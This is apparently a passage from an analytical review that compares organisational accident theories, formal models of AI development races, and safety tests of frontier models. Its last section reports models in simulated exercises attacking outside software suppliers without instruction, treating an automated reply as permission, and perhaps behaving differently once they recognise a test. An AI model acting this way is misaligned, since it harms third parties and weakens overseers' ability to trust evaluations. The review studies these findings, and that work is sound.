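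### Whether a good organisation can run any technology

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it. In a complex system, the parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot work out in time. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with no slack in which to stop it. A nuclear reactor has both properties. A university is complex, but its staff usually have time to sort out a problem before it spreads, and a dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can foresee how it might fail.

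Perrow traced such accidents to the design of the technology, so he did not think better management could remove the danger. He concluded that people should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, and keep some other hazardous technologies under tighter restrictions. His theory of organisational failure thus led him to the kind of policy that the capability view recommends for AI.

Researchers such as Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick were more hopeful. They studied the habits shared by high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the dispute, lists several of these habits, including independent channels of communication, authority for the people closest to a problem to act at once, constant training, and learning from near misses. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in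 *Unsafe at any AUC*, add that such organisations value maintenance as well as innovation and treat small irregularities as conditions that need attention.

The two schools disagree most sharply about redundancy, which high-reliability researchers recommend and Perrow distrusted. Suppose that a device and its backup each fail once in 100 times. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of an event that disables both, such as a fire in the room that houses them, the chance of losing both rises to about 11 in 10,000. A third device in the same room lowers the chance of losing them all only to about 10 in 10,000, and it adds another part that can interact with the others. Putting the third device in another building would help, but planners would have to anticipate the fire to know that the devices should be separated.

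Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. In formerly classified archives, he found what Princeton University Press describes as a hidden history of "close calls", despite the apparently excellent safety record that had made the weapons a promising case for the high-reliability school. His conference paper *Limits of safety* reports that redundant safety devices often produced hidden failures with a common cause, that tight coupling made failures spread quickly, and that people's parochial interests limited what they learned from accidents and near-accidents.

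These findings favour Perrow, but they do not settle the dispute. None of the close calls ended in an accidental nuclear explosion, which a high-reliability researcher can attribute to the remaining safeguards and Sagan can attribute to luck. A list of near-accidents will not show who is right unless it also shows how many more things had to go wrong in each case to cause an explosion. Sagan's *On the Brink*, a review of a later book about nuclear accidents, draws a milder lesson than Perrow did. Sagan writes that accidents will happen, but that no nuclear policy requires more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger. Taking weapons off a hair trigger would loosen the coupling without abolishing the weapons.

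The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-workers have criticised the high-reliability school on different grounds. They accept that organisational factors play a role in almost all accidents (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). But *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the school's conclusions are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

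Leveson also answers Perrow's worry that every added control makes a system more complex. Kroll and colleagues report her as arguing that extra controls can help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking them against it. Controls that people add after each accident tend to stop matching the real system. Redesign that removes a hazard is better still. A factory that stops using an explosive solvent no longer needs an alarm for it, so it becomes both safer and simpler.

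### *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX

Barkett and colleagues use three accidents to illustrate four mechanisms they take from this literature: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight.

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned NASA that freezing weather might stop the rubber O-ring seals from working. NASA's managers challenged the warning, and Thiokol's managers eventually approved the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board. Engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings for years, but each safe return had strengthened the belief that it was tolerable. NASA had also delayed the launch several times, and the burden of proof about safety had shifted from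 those who wanted to launch to those who urged caution.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, gives the final record as two losses in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. Even at the engineers' figure, there was about an 82% chance of completing 20 flights in a row without a loss, so 20 safe flights early in the programme were little evidence of which estimate was right. Feynman thought the eroded seals were better evidence than the safe returns, because the design did not allow for any erosion and each eroded seal was therefore a warning.

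Writers draw different lessons from this accident. AI Safety Book blames negligence and uses the accident to show that disasters can happen without competitive pressure. Barkett and colleagues, following Vaughan, count the launch schedule as production pressure, even though NASA had no commercial rival in their account.

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979 when a relief valve stuck open. Control-room instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's condition. Their training had covered expected anomalies but not this combination. The accident melted part of the core and destroyed the reactor, though according to World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* it injured nobody.

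Barkett and colleagues present this as a case of structural secrecy, in which operators had got used to handling minor anomalies informally, without reporting them, so the information never reached anyone who could act on it. They describe years of such workarounds, but the World Nuclear Association calls the reactor "almost brand new" at the time, so these habits had little time to develop in that unit. They may have come from the older reactor next door, which had run since 1974, or from the industry at large. Perrow's explanation, that the system was too complex and too tightly coupled for anyone to follow, does not depend on a long history of bad habits. Barkett and colleagues call the two explanations complementary, and they may both be true, but structural secrecy suggests improving reporting, whereas Perrow's explanation suggests closing reactors.

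The Boeing 737 MAX shows these mechanisms in a commercial setting. When Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing chose to modify its existing 737 because this was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and would spare airlines costly simulator training. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations, but during development Boeing expanded its authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable as it was made. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data led the software to push down the noses of two aircraft. The pilots could not override it, and both aircraft crashed.

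Past success reassured people here too. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's good record in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provided little independent check, because Boeing employees acting on the agency's behalf did much of the safety analysis. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns.

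This is probably the clearest of the three cases for the neglect view. Engineers already knew how to avoid depending on one sensor by adding a second. NASA could likewise have delayed the *Challenger* launch until the weather was warmer. Neither case helps show what happens when an organisation faces a hazard that nobody yet knows how to remove.

### *Columbia*, and reforms that did not last

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned its booster rockets. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, and seven more people, after a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the accident was a product of the shuttle programme's history and management rather than a random event. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's judgement that the agency's culture contributed as much to the loss as the foam did.

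The reforms made after the *Challenger* accident did not last. In a passage reproduced by the Center for Public Integrity, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that practices from the time of *Challenger* had returned by the eve of the *Columbia* accident, including schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about deviations from expected performance. The board had "no confidence" that other corrective actions would make the shuttle safer without changes in management, and it expected people inside NASA to resist those changes.

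The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report is not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, although readers often treat it as such. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents. The board did, however, look beyond NASA and examine three organisations that manage high risk successfully, which is more than most accident inquiries do.

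In its history of the programme, the board also attributed part of the failure to the spacecraft itself. It found that political compromises and technical ambition had produced an inherently vulnerable vehicle whose safe operation was beyond NASA's organisational abilities at the time. That finding fits both the neglect view and the capability view. NASA could have become a better organisation or flown a less demanding spacecraft, and the board did not say which would have been easier.

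### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Studies of disasters cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. Suppose that 1,000 organisations run hazardous technology and that 900 of them work under heavy schedule pressure. Nine of those 900 have a disaster, and so does one of the other 100. Investigators who study the ten disasters will find schedule pressure in nine of them, even though the disaster rate is 1% with or without it.

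Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them exhaustively, and organisations that have not failed do not open their records in this way. They say the cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they lead to failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail, which found evidence of normalised deviance in all five industries. This suggests that the process is common. But if it is common in organisations that never have a disaster, finding it in a company does not show that a disaster is coming.

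Hindsight also makes it easy to fit different explanations to the same accident. AI Safety Book attributes the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant to poor safety protocols and an inadequately prepared crew. Kroll and colleagues use the same accident as an example of a rushed industry, of engineers losing track of small changes to the control rods, and of investigators unfairly blaming operators who insisted they had followed procedure. Each account may be partly right, but an accident that fits so many explanations is a weak test of any of them.

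High-reliability research has the reverse problem, since researchers picked the organisations for their good records and some of them may have been lucky. Even the record of the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began in 1963 after the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, is counted in different ways. *Reflections on safety* says that the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. It excludes the *Scorpion*, lost in 1968, because schedule pressure had kept it from being certified. Kroll and colleagues treat the *Scorpion* as covered by the programme and count it as the only loss. Their count seems fairer, because the Navy cut the safety work from the *Scorpion*'s overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, and a safety programme's record should include losses that follow when people skip it to save time. Even so, one loss since 1963 is a remarkable record.

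### What changed at American reactors after 1979

A study that covers nearly a whole industry avoids much of this selection problem. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) followed all 47 American nuclear plants above a certain size that were in commercial operation before 1976. They measured the risk that a running reactor would have an unplanned outage. Most of these outages begin with a scram, an emergency shutdown that heavily stresses the equipment and so raises the risk of a serious accident. Their data covered 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991, and they adjusted for the time since refuelling and the length of the previous outage.

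The average risk of an unplanned outage at US nuclear plants was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91. The fall was statistically significant at 27 of the 47 plants studied, and the risk did not rise significantly at any of them. Over the same period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspected plants more closely and closed some for years at a time. The companies set up their own monitoring body, which had more than 400 staff by 1985. The number of full-scale control room simulators for training rose from 12 in 1979 to 71 in 1988.

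David and colleagues give two reasons to think that the reforms contributed to the improvement, though they do not claim to have proved it. First, the plants improved faster in their second decade, when the slower reforms should have been taking effect, whereas plants that only learn from experience usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Second, the improvement was greatest at the plants that had been worst, which regulators had most reason to press. If those plants had only appeared to improve by chance, the best plants should have appeared to get worse, but their performance stayed stable.

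Their results also suggest that management matters even when the technology is roughly the same. Reactors that shared a site and an operator performed alike in ten of the eleven groups examined, while similar reactors under different companies sometimes performed very differently. In both the earliest and latest periods, the highest-risk plant had more than eight times the risk of the lowest-risk plant. Differences in age, size and construction probably account for some of that gap, so it doesn't precisely measure differences in care.

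Before the accident, the surviving reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of any plant. It had the same valve flaw as the reactor that failed, but the flaw had not shown up in its record, which should worry anyone who uses indicators such as outage risk to judge safety.

Later figures from the regulator are consistent with this. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* reports that significant safety events fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007, and automatic reactor shutdowns (scrams) from over 500 a year to about 50. The NRC is itself responsible for the industry's safety, however, and its figures begin six years after the accident. They also count warning events rather than meltdowns, which are too rare to give a reliable trend.

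Outside pressure seems to have mattered a good deal. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the Three Mile Island accident as a natural experiment because it made regulation suddenly and permanently stricter. But the change affected every American plant at once, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture back further, to protesters who learned enough engineering to challenge individual plants, and says that a Republican Congress attacked that culture in the 1990s. The NRC's indicators nevertheless kept improving, so either the attack did less damage than the article suggests or the indicators did not capture it.

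Reactors are therefore the best evidence that an industry can become safer through care, and they count against a fatalistic reading of Vaughan or Perrow. But the study covered the same plants throughout, so their operators had 16 years to learn to run machines whose power hardly changed. They had also already had an accident that caused widespread alarm but no injuries. AI developers replace their most capable models within months, so the lessons from one model may be out of date before developers finish applying them.

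### Applying the theories to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are now at work at once in AI development, in companies that are mostly no more than about a decade old.

| Mechanism | Earlier example | Claimed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping launch schedule | Competition between a few companies, and between the United States and China |
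| False assurance | Flights that survived O-ring erosion | Good benchmark scores, and releases that no catastrophe followed |
| Structural secrecy | Unreported anomalies at Three Mile Island | Safety researchers whose concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Eroded oversight | Boeing employees doing the FAA's work | Companies that write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

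The companies' published policies show that they largely set and apply their own rules, but the claim about secrecy depends more on what departing employees have said. "Erosion" also does not quite fit oversight that never existed. Barkett and colleagues call AI governance embryonic, and they note that in a new field, practices that would count as deviant elsewhere become the standard. Because there was no norm to depart from, AI developers were less like NASA in 1986 than like an industry that had not yet made a plan, at least until they began to publish safety frameworks that others could see them keep or break.

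Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions they describe are consistent with drift but do not prove it, since one would also expect revised policies and departing researchers in organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish drift from learning, they suggest checking whether policy revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves. They also acknowledge that they conflate companies and states, whose incentives differ.

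Barkett and colleagues also concede that the engineering analogy is imperfect. An inspector can remove an O-ring and measure its erosion, but people may not be sure whether a model's strange output is an anomaly. They think this makes matters worse, since people cannot correct faults they cannot see. They do not discuss another difference, which is that a capable model might behave better because someone is inspecting it, whereas an O-ring does not. False reassurance would then come from the model's capabilities as much as from the organisation.

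Finally, they concede that people who work on AI are far more aware of these risks than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They argue that awareness does not help if the structure stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The loss of *Columbia* gives their argument some support, since according to *Reflections on safety*, NASA was studying SUBSAFE to improve its own practices just before the accident.

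If drift can happen without negligence, urging developers to care more will not stop it. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the power to delay a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. They would require evidence of safety before each stage of a release, instead of requiring evidence of danger to stop one. They also propose an independent investigator modelled on the US body that investigates air accidents. All of these proposals depend on someone being able to produce or recognise evidence that a model is safe.

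Other writers who apply this tradition to AI share the diagnosis, but not all of them worry about catastrophe. A 2023 overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues lists organisational risk alongside malicious use, competition and uncontrollable AI. AI Safety Book, which accompanies Hendrycks's textbook, recommends that developers adopt high-reliability habits such as questioning assumptions and preparing for surprises. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of a disaster caused by AI in itself or by hypothetical future systems. They argue that such talk distracts from harm in actual use.

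The paper's title refers to the area under the curve (AUC), a common score for how well a model sorts cases, and to Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry. The paper argues that a good score describes one component, whereas safety is a property of the whole system of models, people, incentives and rules. It cites Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe (2023) for the view that AI safety is as much a social and organisational matter as safety in older industries. By its account, Raji and Dobbe want researchers to study AI accidents as failures of whole systems and to stop treating "AI safety" as a property of models.

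In one of their examples, developers of a health care model were explicitly concerned about bias but used the cost of a patient's past care to estimate how ill the patient was. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. No component had malfunctioned, and a test of how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

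Kroll and colleagues warn against trying to install a safety culture as if it were software. Experiments on teams have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues regard the objections as a formality. Kroll and colleagues argue that the organisation must agree beforehand that certain warnings will be decisive. Large internet companies do something like this with an "error budget", a limit on how unreliable a service may become before the company delays new features. Managers can override it, but the company deliberately makes this difficult. The arrangement works partly because an unreliable service loses customers. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect that pressure will have to come from outside, chiefly from regulation.

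Their argument is persuasive about today's products but weaker against the strong capability view, which they set aside without answering. Leveson's methods need an explicit model of the system in which analysts can trace the paths to harm, and a system much more capable than the analysts might find a path they had left out. Kroll and colleagues themselves leave open whether the methods carry over to AI, which developers train on examples rather than program with explicit rules. If nobody can build an adequate model of a highly capable AI system, Leveson's answer to Perrow cannot be used for that system, and Perrow's case for leaving some technologies alone becomes harder to dismiss.

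## Formal models of how competition lowers safety effort

In formal models of an AI race, developers understand the danger and cut precautions anyway, because a rival who cuts more will finish first. These developers roughly match the "amoral calculator" that Vaughan rejected as an explanation of the *Challenger* launch. The models leave out organisational failures such as drift, forgetting and hidden reports, so bad organisation cannot explain any loss of safety in them.

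### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Many later papers start from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is its skill at building AI rather than what its AI can do. Each chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

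A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A losing team therefore gets a positive payoff only if the winner avoids a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level just below s minus the gap in capability. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of almost s − gap, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent between the two when

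s − gap = s(1 − e), which gives s = gap / e

If the leader were any safer than this, the follower would overtake it. The leader has no reason to be less safe, since it already wins at this level. When the gap is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With enmity of 0.5, it chooses safety of 0.6 and the chance is 40%. In the second case, the follower expects a payoff of 0.3 whether it wins with safety just under 0.3 or loses and gets half the value of an AI with a 60% chance of avoiding disaster.

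A closer race is more dangerous because a follower that is only slightly behind can overtake by giving up very little safety. The leader must then give up nearly all of its own safety to make overtaking unattractive. At an enmity of 1, a gap of 0.05 means a 95% chance of disaster. When the teams are evenly matched, safety falls to zero at any enmity above zero, even if each team only slightly prefers winning, because each can win by being very slightly less careful than the other.

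### More teams and more information

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters a lot compared with taking risks. With a maximum of 2 and enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
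|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability, even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows every capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that does not know where it stands in the race has less reason to cut safety, because it cannot tell whether a small cut would make it win, but it does know that the cut would make its AI more dangerous if it won. The last two rows do not always fall in this order. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own capability.

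Adding teams makes disaster more likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and also when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make disaster less likely. For example, at an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and the most capable of five teams is seldom weak.

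In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the number of firms through a different mechanism. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the total towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) has a negative expected value for them.

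### What one careful developer can change

Persuading the leading team to take more care can raise the chance of disaster. Suppose the gap between the teams is 0.3, enmity is 1, and the leader raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.5. The follower can now win with safety just under 0.2, and it will do so because losing is worth nothing to it. The chance of disaster rises from 70% to 80%. Doubling the gap or halving the enmity would have cut it to 40%.

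Persuading the follower could do more good. If the follower committed to total safety, the leader could also be totally safe and still win. But the commitment would have to be binding, because once the leader chose total safety, the follower could win by breaking it and choosing safety just under 0.7. Every team close enough to threaten the leader would also have to make the same commitment. For this reason, a developer may make a pause commitment conditional on what its competitors do.

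In this model, teams neglect safety because it is a rational response to their rivals and to the value of winning, not because they plan poorly. Urging them to build a better safety culture would therefore do little, whereas changing the gap, the enmity or the rules would do a lot. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to study a promise by developers to share exceptionally large profits, which would make losing the race less bad.

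Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter AI companies from testing one another's models, sharing incident reports or agreeing to pause. He proposes legal safe harbours for such cooperation.

None of this is evidence against the strong capability view, because the model assumes that view is false. In the model, a team can always make its system completely safe by accepting a disadvantage in the race, so a team with no rivals would do so and face no risk. If even the best precautions left a 60% chance of disaster, ending the race and building the system carefully would not reduce the risk below 60%.

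### Safety work that does more than slow a developer down

In Armstrong's model, each unit of safety a team adds reduces its speed by one unit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two rival economies that each value their own capability minus some multiple of the other's. Its result that both provide too little safety depends on a similar tradeoff, in which alignment work slows the growth of capability. If alignment work instead speeds up that growth, perhaps because a more controllable model is also more useful for research, a racing developer has a selfish reason to do some of it, though it may still do too little.

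Safety research can also encourage developers to go faster by making speed less dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe at one ruins all three, and each month of lead improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, it lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the companies followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the race would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

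In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Requiring each company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, lowers the chance to 54%. Adding a common limit on speed lowers it to 4%. Gan concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 on safety controls and audits, would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

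One company's restraint lowers the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model, whereas in Armstrong's it could raise the risk. If one of the three companies in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction that the common rule would bring. The results differ because every company's research adds to the risk in Gan's model, while only the winner's precautions affect it in Armstrong's.

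Liability would change what a careless developer stands to lose. In the baseline of Gan's model, each of the three companies takes account of only a third of the danger its own speed creates. In a variant, each takes account of all of it, roughly as a perfect liability rule among the three would require. Capability research then falls to 3.1% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 33%. Real liability would probably achieve less, since a company cannot pay out more than its assets are worth, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court to make it pay.

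A developer may accept considerable risk even when it bears all of that risk itself. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which safe development is slower and more expensive, and only developers who skip safety face the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a similar game, which human subjects also played. Two safe developers earn 59 each, while one that cuts corners against a safe rival earns 121.6 unless a setback wipes out its winnings. Cutting corners therefore has the higher expected payoff until the chance of a setback reaches about 51.5%. Between there and about 92%, a developer does better by matching the other's choice. Above 92%, safety always has the higher expected payoff.

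### Shared knowledge and shared danger

Gan also considers companies that publish every capability finding immediately. No company can then get ahead, and each company's research moves the whole industry towards the danger, so companies slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. Publication would achieve less in practice, because companies release findings late and keep some private, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

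Competing firms can also benefit from the same safety knowledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms, with danger beginning when the more capable one passes a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a steady rate that neither firm controls, as alignment research or public preparedness might, and both firms benefit from it. Each firm can speed up or slow down at any time in response to the other.

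The firms' behavior depends on how dangerous it is to be past the threshold. Suppose that a firm's profits grow at rate 2 with its own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's, that the threshold rises at half the firms' top speed, and that disaster arrives at a constant rate beyond it. If that rate is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, so they race. Between 0.5 and 1, they can sustain either racing or a safe pace. Above 1, they can sustain a safe pace but not unconditional racing. If the threshold rose at nine tenths of top speed, the two cut-offs would drop to 0.1 and 0.2.

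Faster safety progress therefore makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas in Gan's it makes companies race harder. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep pace with the threshold, so they give up less growth by staying behind it when it rises faster. In Gan's model, development is never safe, and better safety research only makes each step less dangerous. Which model fits AI better depends on whether developers can recognise a safe pace.

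When the danger is middling, two firms that both prefer to pace themselves may still race because each expects the other to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common assumption that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the model, that objection holds when the danger is high or middling, but not when it is low.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also know how dangerous their technology is. Managers who underestimated the danger as badly as NASA's did would race in conditions where well-informed managers would pace. Bad organisation could therefore cause a race that incentives alone would not. This restores some of the support that the neglect view loses in Armstrong's model.

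### What rivals can see of one another

In Armstrong's model, information makes teams less safe, but the teams choose once and cannot respond to what their rivals do. When teams can respond, seeing that a rival has stopped often helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms can each stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, the two can keep each other racing forever, and disaster is then certain.

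However, better monitoring does not always help. In a second version of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be the type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. When trust is middling, they may either stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection can then rule out stopping at once, because a firm loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping at once becomes possible again.

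Monitoring is harder when firms keep important models in-house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models firms that can hide what they have built until they release it. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain a safe pace only if the delay before release is short, because a long delay lets a firm that cheats build a large lead before anyone notices.

A pause that both sides want may also become harder to police as it goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop capability research but keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly breaks it can reach the frozen frontier. In the paper's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start, but less than six after two years of pause. Monitoring is worth its cost only while that time stays above about 6.9 months, so the agreement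 can last until month 18.9. The limit moves to month 25.5 if both countries do verified safety research, or to month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.

### The size of the effect

These models can't show how much competition lowers safety in real companies. Armstrong's formula can give a 70% chance of disaster or no chance, depending on the gap and the enmity, and nobody has measured either in units of safety. RAND, an American research organisation, concedes that its model of a race between countries leaves out much of the complexity of today's races.

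Gan says that his figures, which look more concrete, describe a scenario rather than estimate the risk. The 75% comes from the judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, and he sets how strongly the prize depends on speed so that they choose that share. His finding that competition explains most of the speed therefore follows partly from his assumptions.

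The share of the danger he attributes to competition for the prize also depends on the order of the calculation, as it did when capability and care multiplied. Removing that competition first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it after the companies count all the danger they create closes 39%. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

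Competition may raise safety effort in some settings and lower it in others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome, so researchers have to establish the effect of competition in each setting. To do this for frontier developers, they would need internal records showing, for example, whether a company shortened its safety tests after a rival announced a release, and how long it tested comparable models when no rival was close.

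## Experiments that vary capability or precaution

Researchers outside the companies rarely see internal records, but they can test models directly, changing either capability or precautions while holding the other fixed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, has run many of the recent experiments. Most change either the model or the precaution but not both, so they bear on the dispute only indirectly.

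### The same test with different models

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's tests of whether OpenAI models would carry out a supply-chain attack during simulated security exercises. Such an attack means tampering with software that the target gets from somebody else. Each model had a target to break into, its earlier attempts had failed, and it seemed to have internet access by accident. Nobody had asked for a supply-chain attack, and the developers of the software had no part in the exercise. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, using other AI models to simulate the outside world so that the tested model could not reach any real system.

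AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the filters that normally block attacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, but it faced only some of the scenarios.

These figures could reflect what the models can do or what they tend to do. To complete an attack, a model has to attempt one and then succeed, so the rate is a product:

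rate of completed attacks = (chance of an attempt) × (chance that an attempt succeeds)

Astra's rate is about 4.6 times Sol's. Sol may have tried as often as Astra but succeeded about a fifth as often, or been equally skilled but tried about a fifth as often.

There are signs of both. Runs often ended because the model lacked the skill to register a fake account before its budget ran out. But in the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early testing, it also asked its operator for permission in 82% of runs, whereas the older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked. It was automatically instructed to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

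Two other tests come closer to separating ability from tendency. In the first, AISI told models to take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy, so this test measured ability. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) gives the number of successes. In the second, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and counted how often its graders flagged each model's actions as seriously misaligned.

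| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a hardened network on instruction | No successes | 11 of 11 completed runs | Ability |
| Attacking outsiders without instruction | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs | Both |
| Serious misbehaviour on coding tasks | About twice as many flags as Astra | About half as many flags as Sol | Tendency |

Astra is the more able model. By OpenAI's count it also behaves better on ordinary work, yet it attacked outsiders more often when it was stuck on a hard task. Both results can be true because a model's behaviour can depend on the situation. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and it acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Greater ability probably explains part of the rise from 6.3% to 29.2%, but the published results do not show how much.

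AISI's simulations have the same difficulty. Souly and colleagues think Astra may have attacked partly because it had noticed signs that its environment wasn't real. If so, it might attack less often outside a simulation. But a model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real could still do harm if it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic found that in four incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access.

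Another weakness is that no two models differ only in capability. Astra and Sol also differ in their training data and in how OpenAI rewarded them during training. Because AISI had switched off the filters, the comparison also does not show how much a careful developer's safeguards would have reduced either rate.

### A fixed defence against newer models

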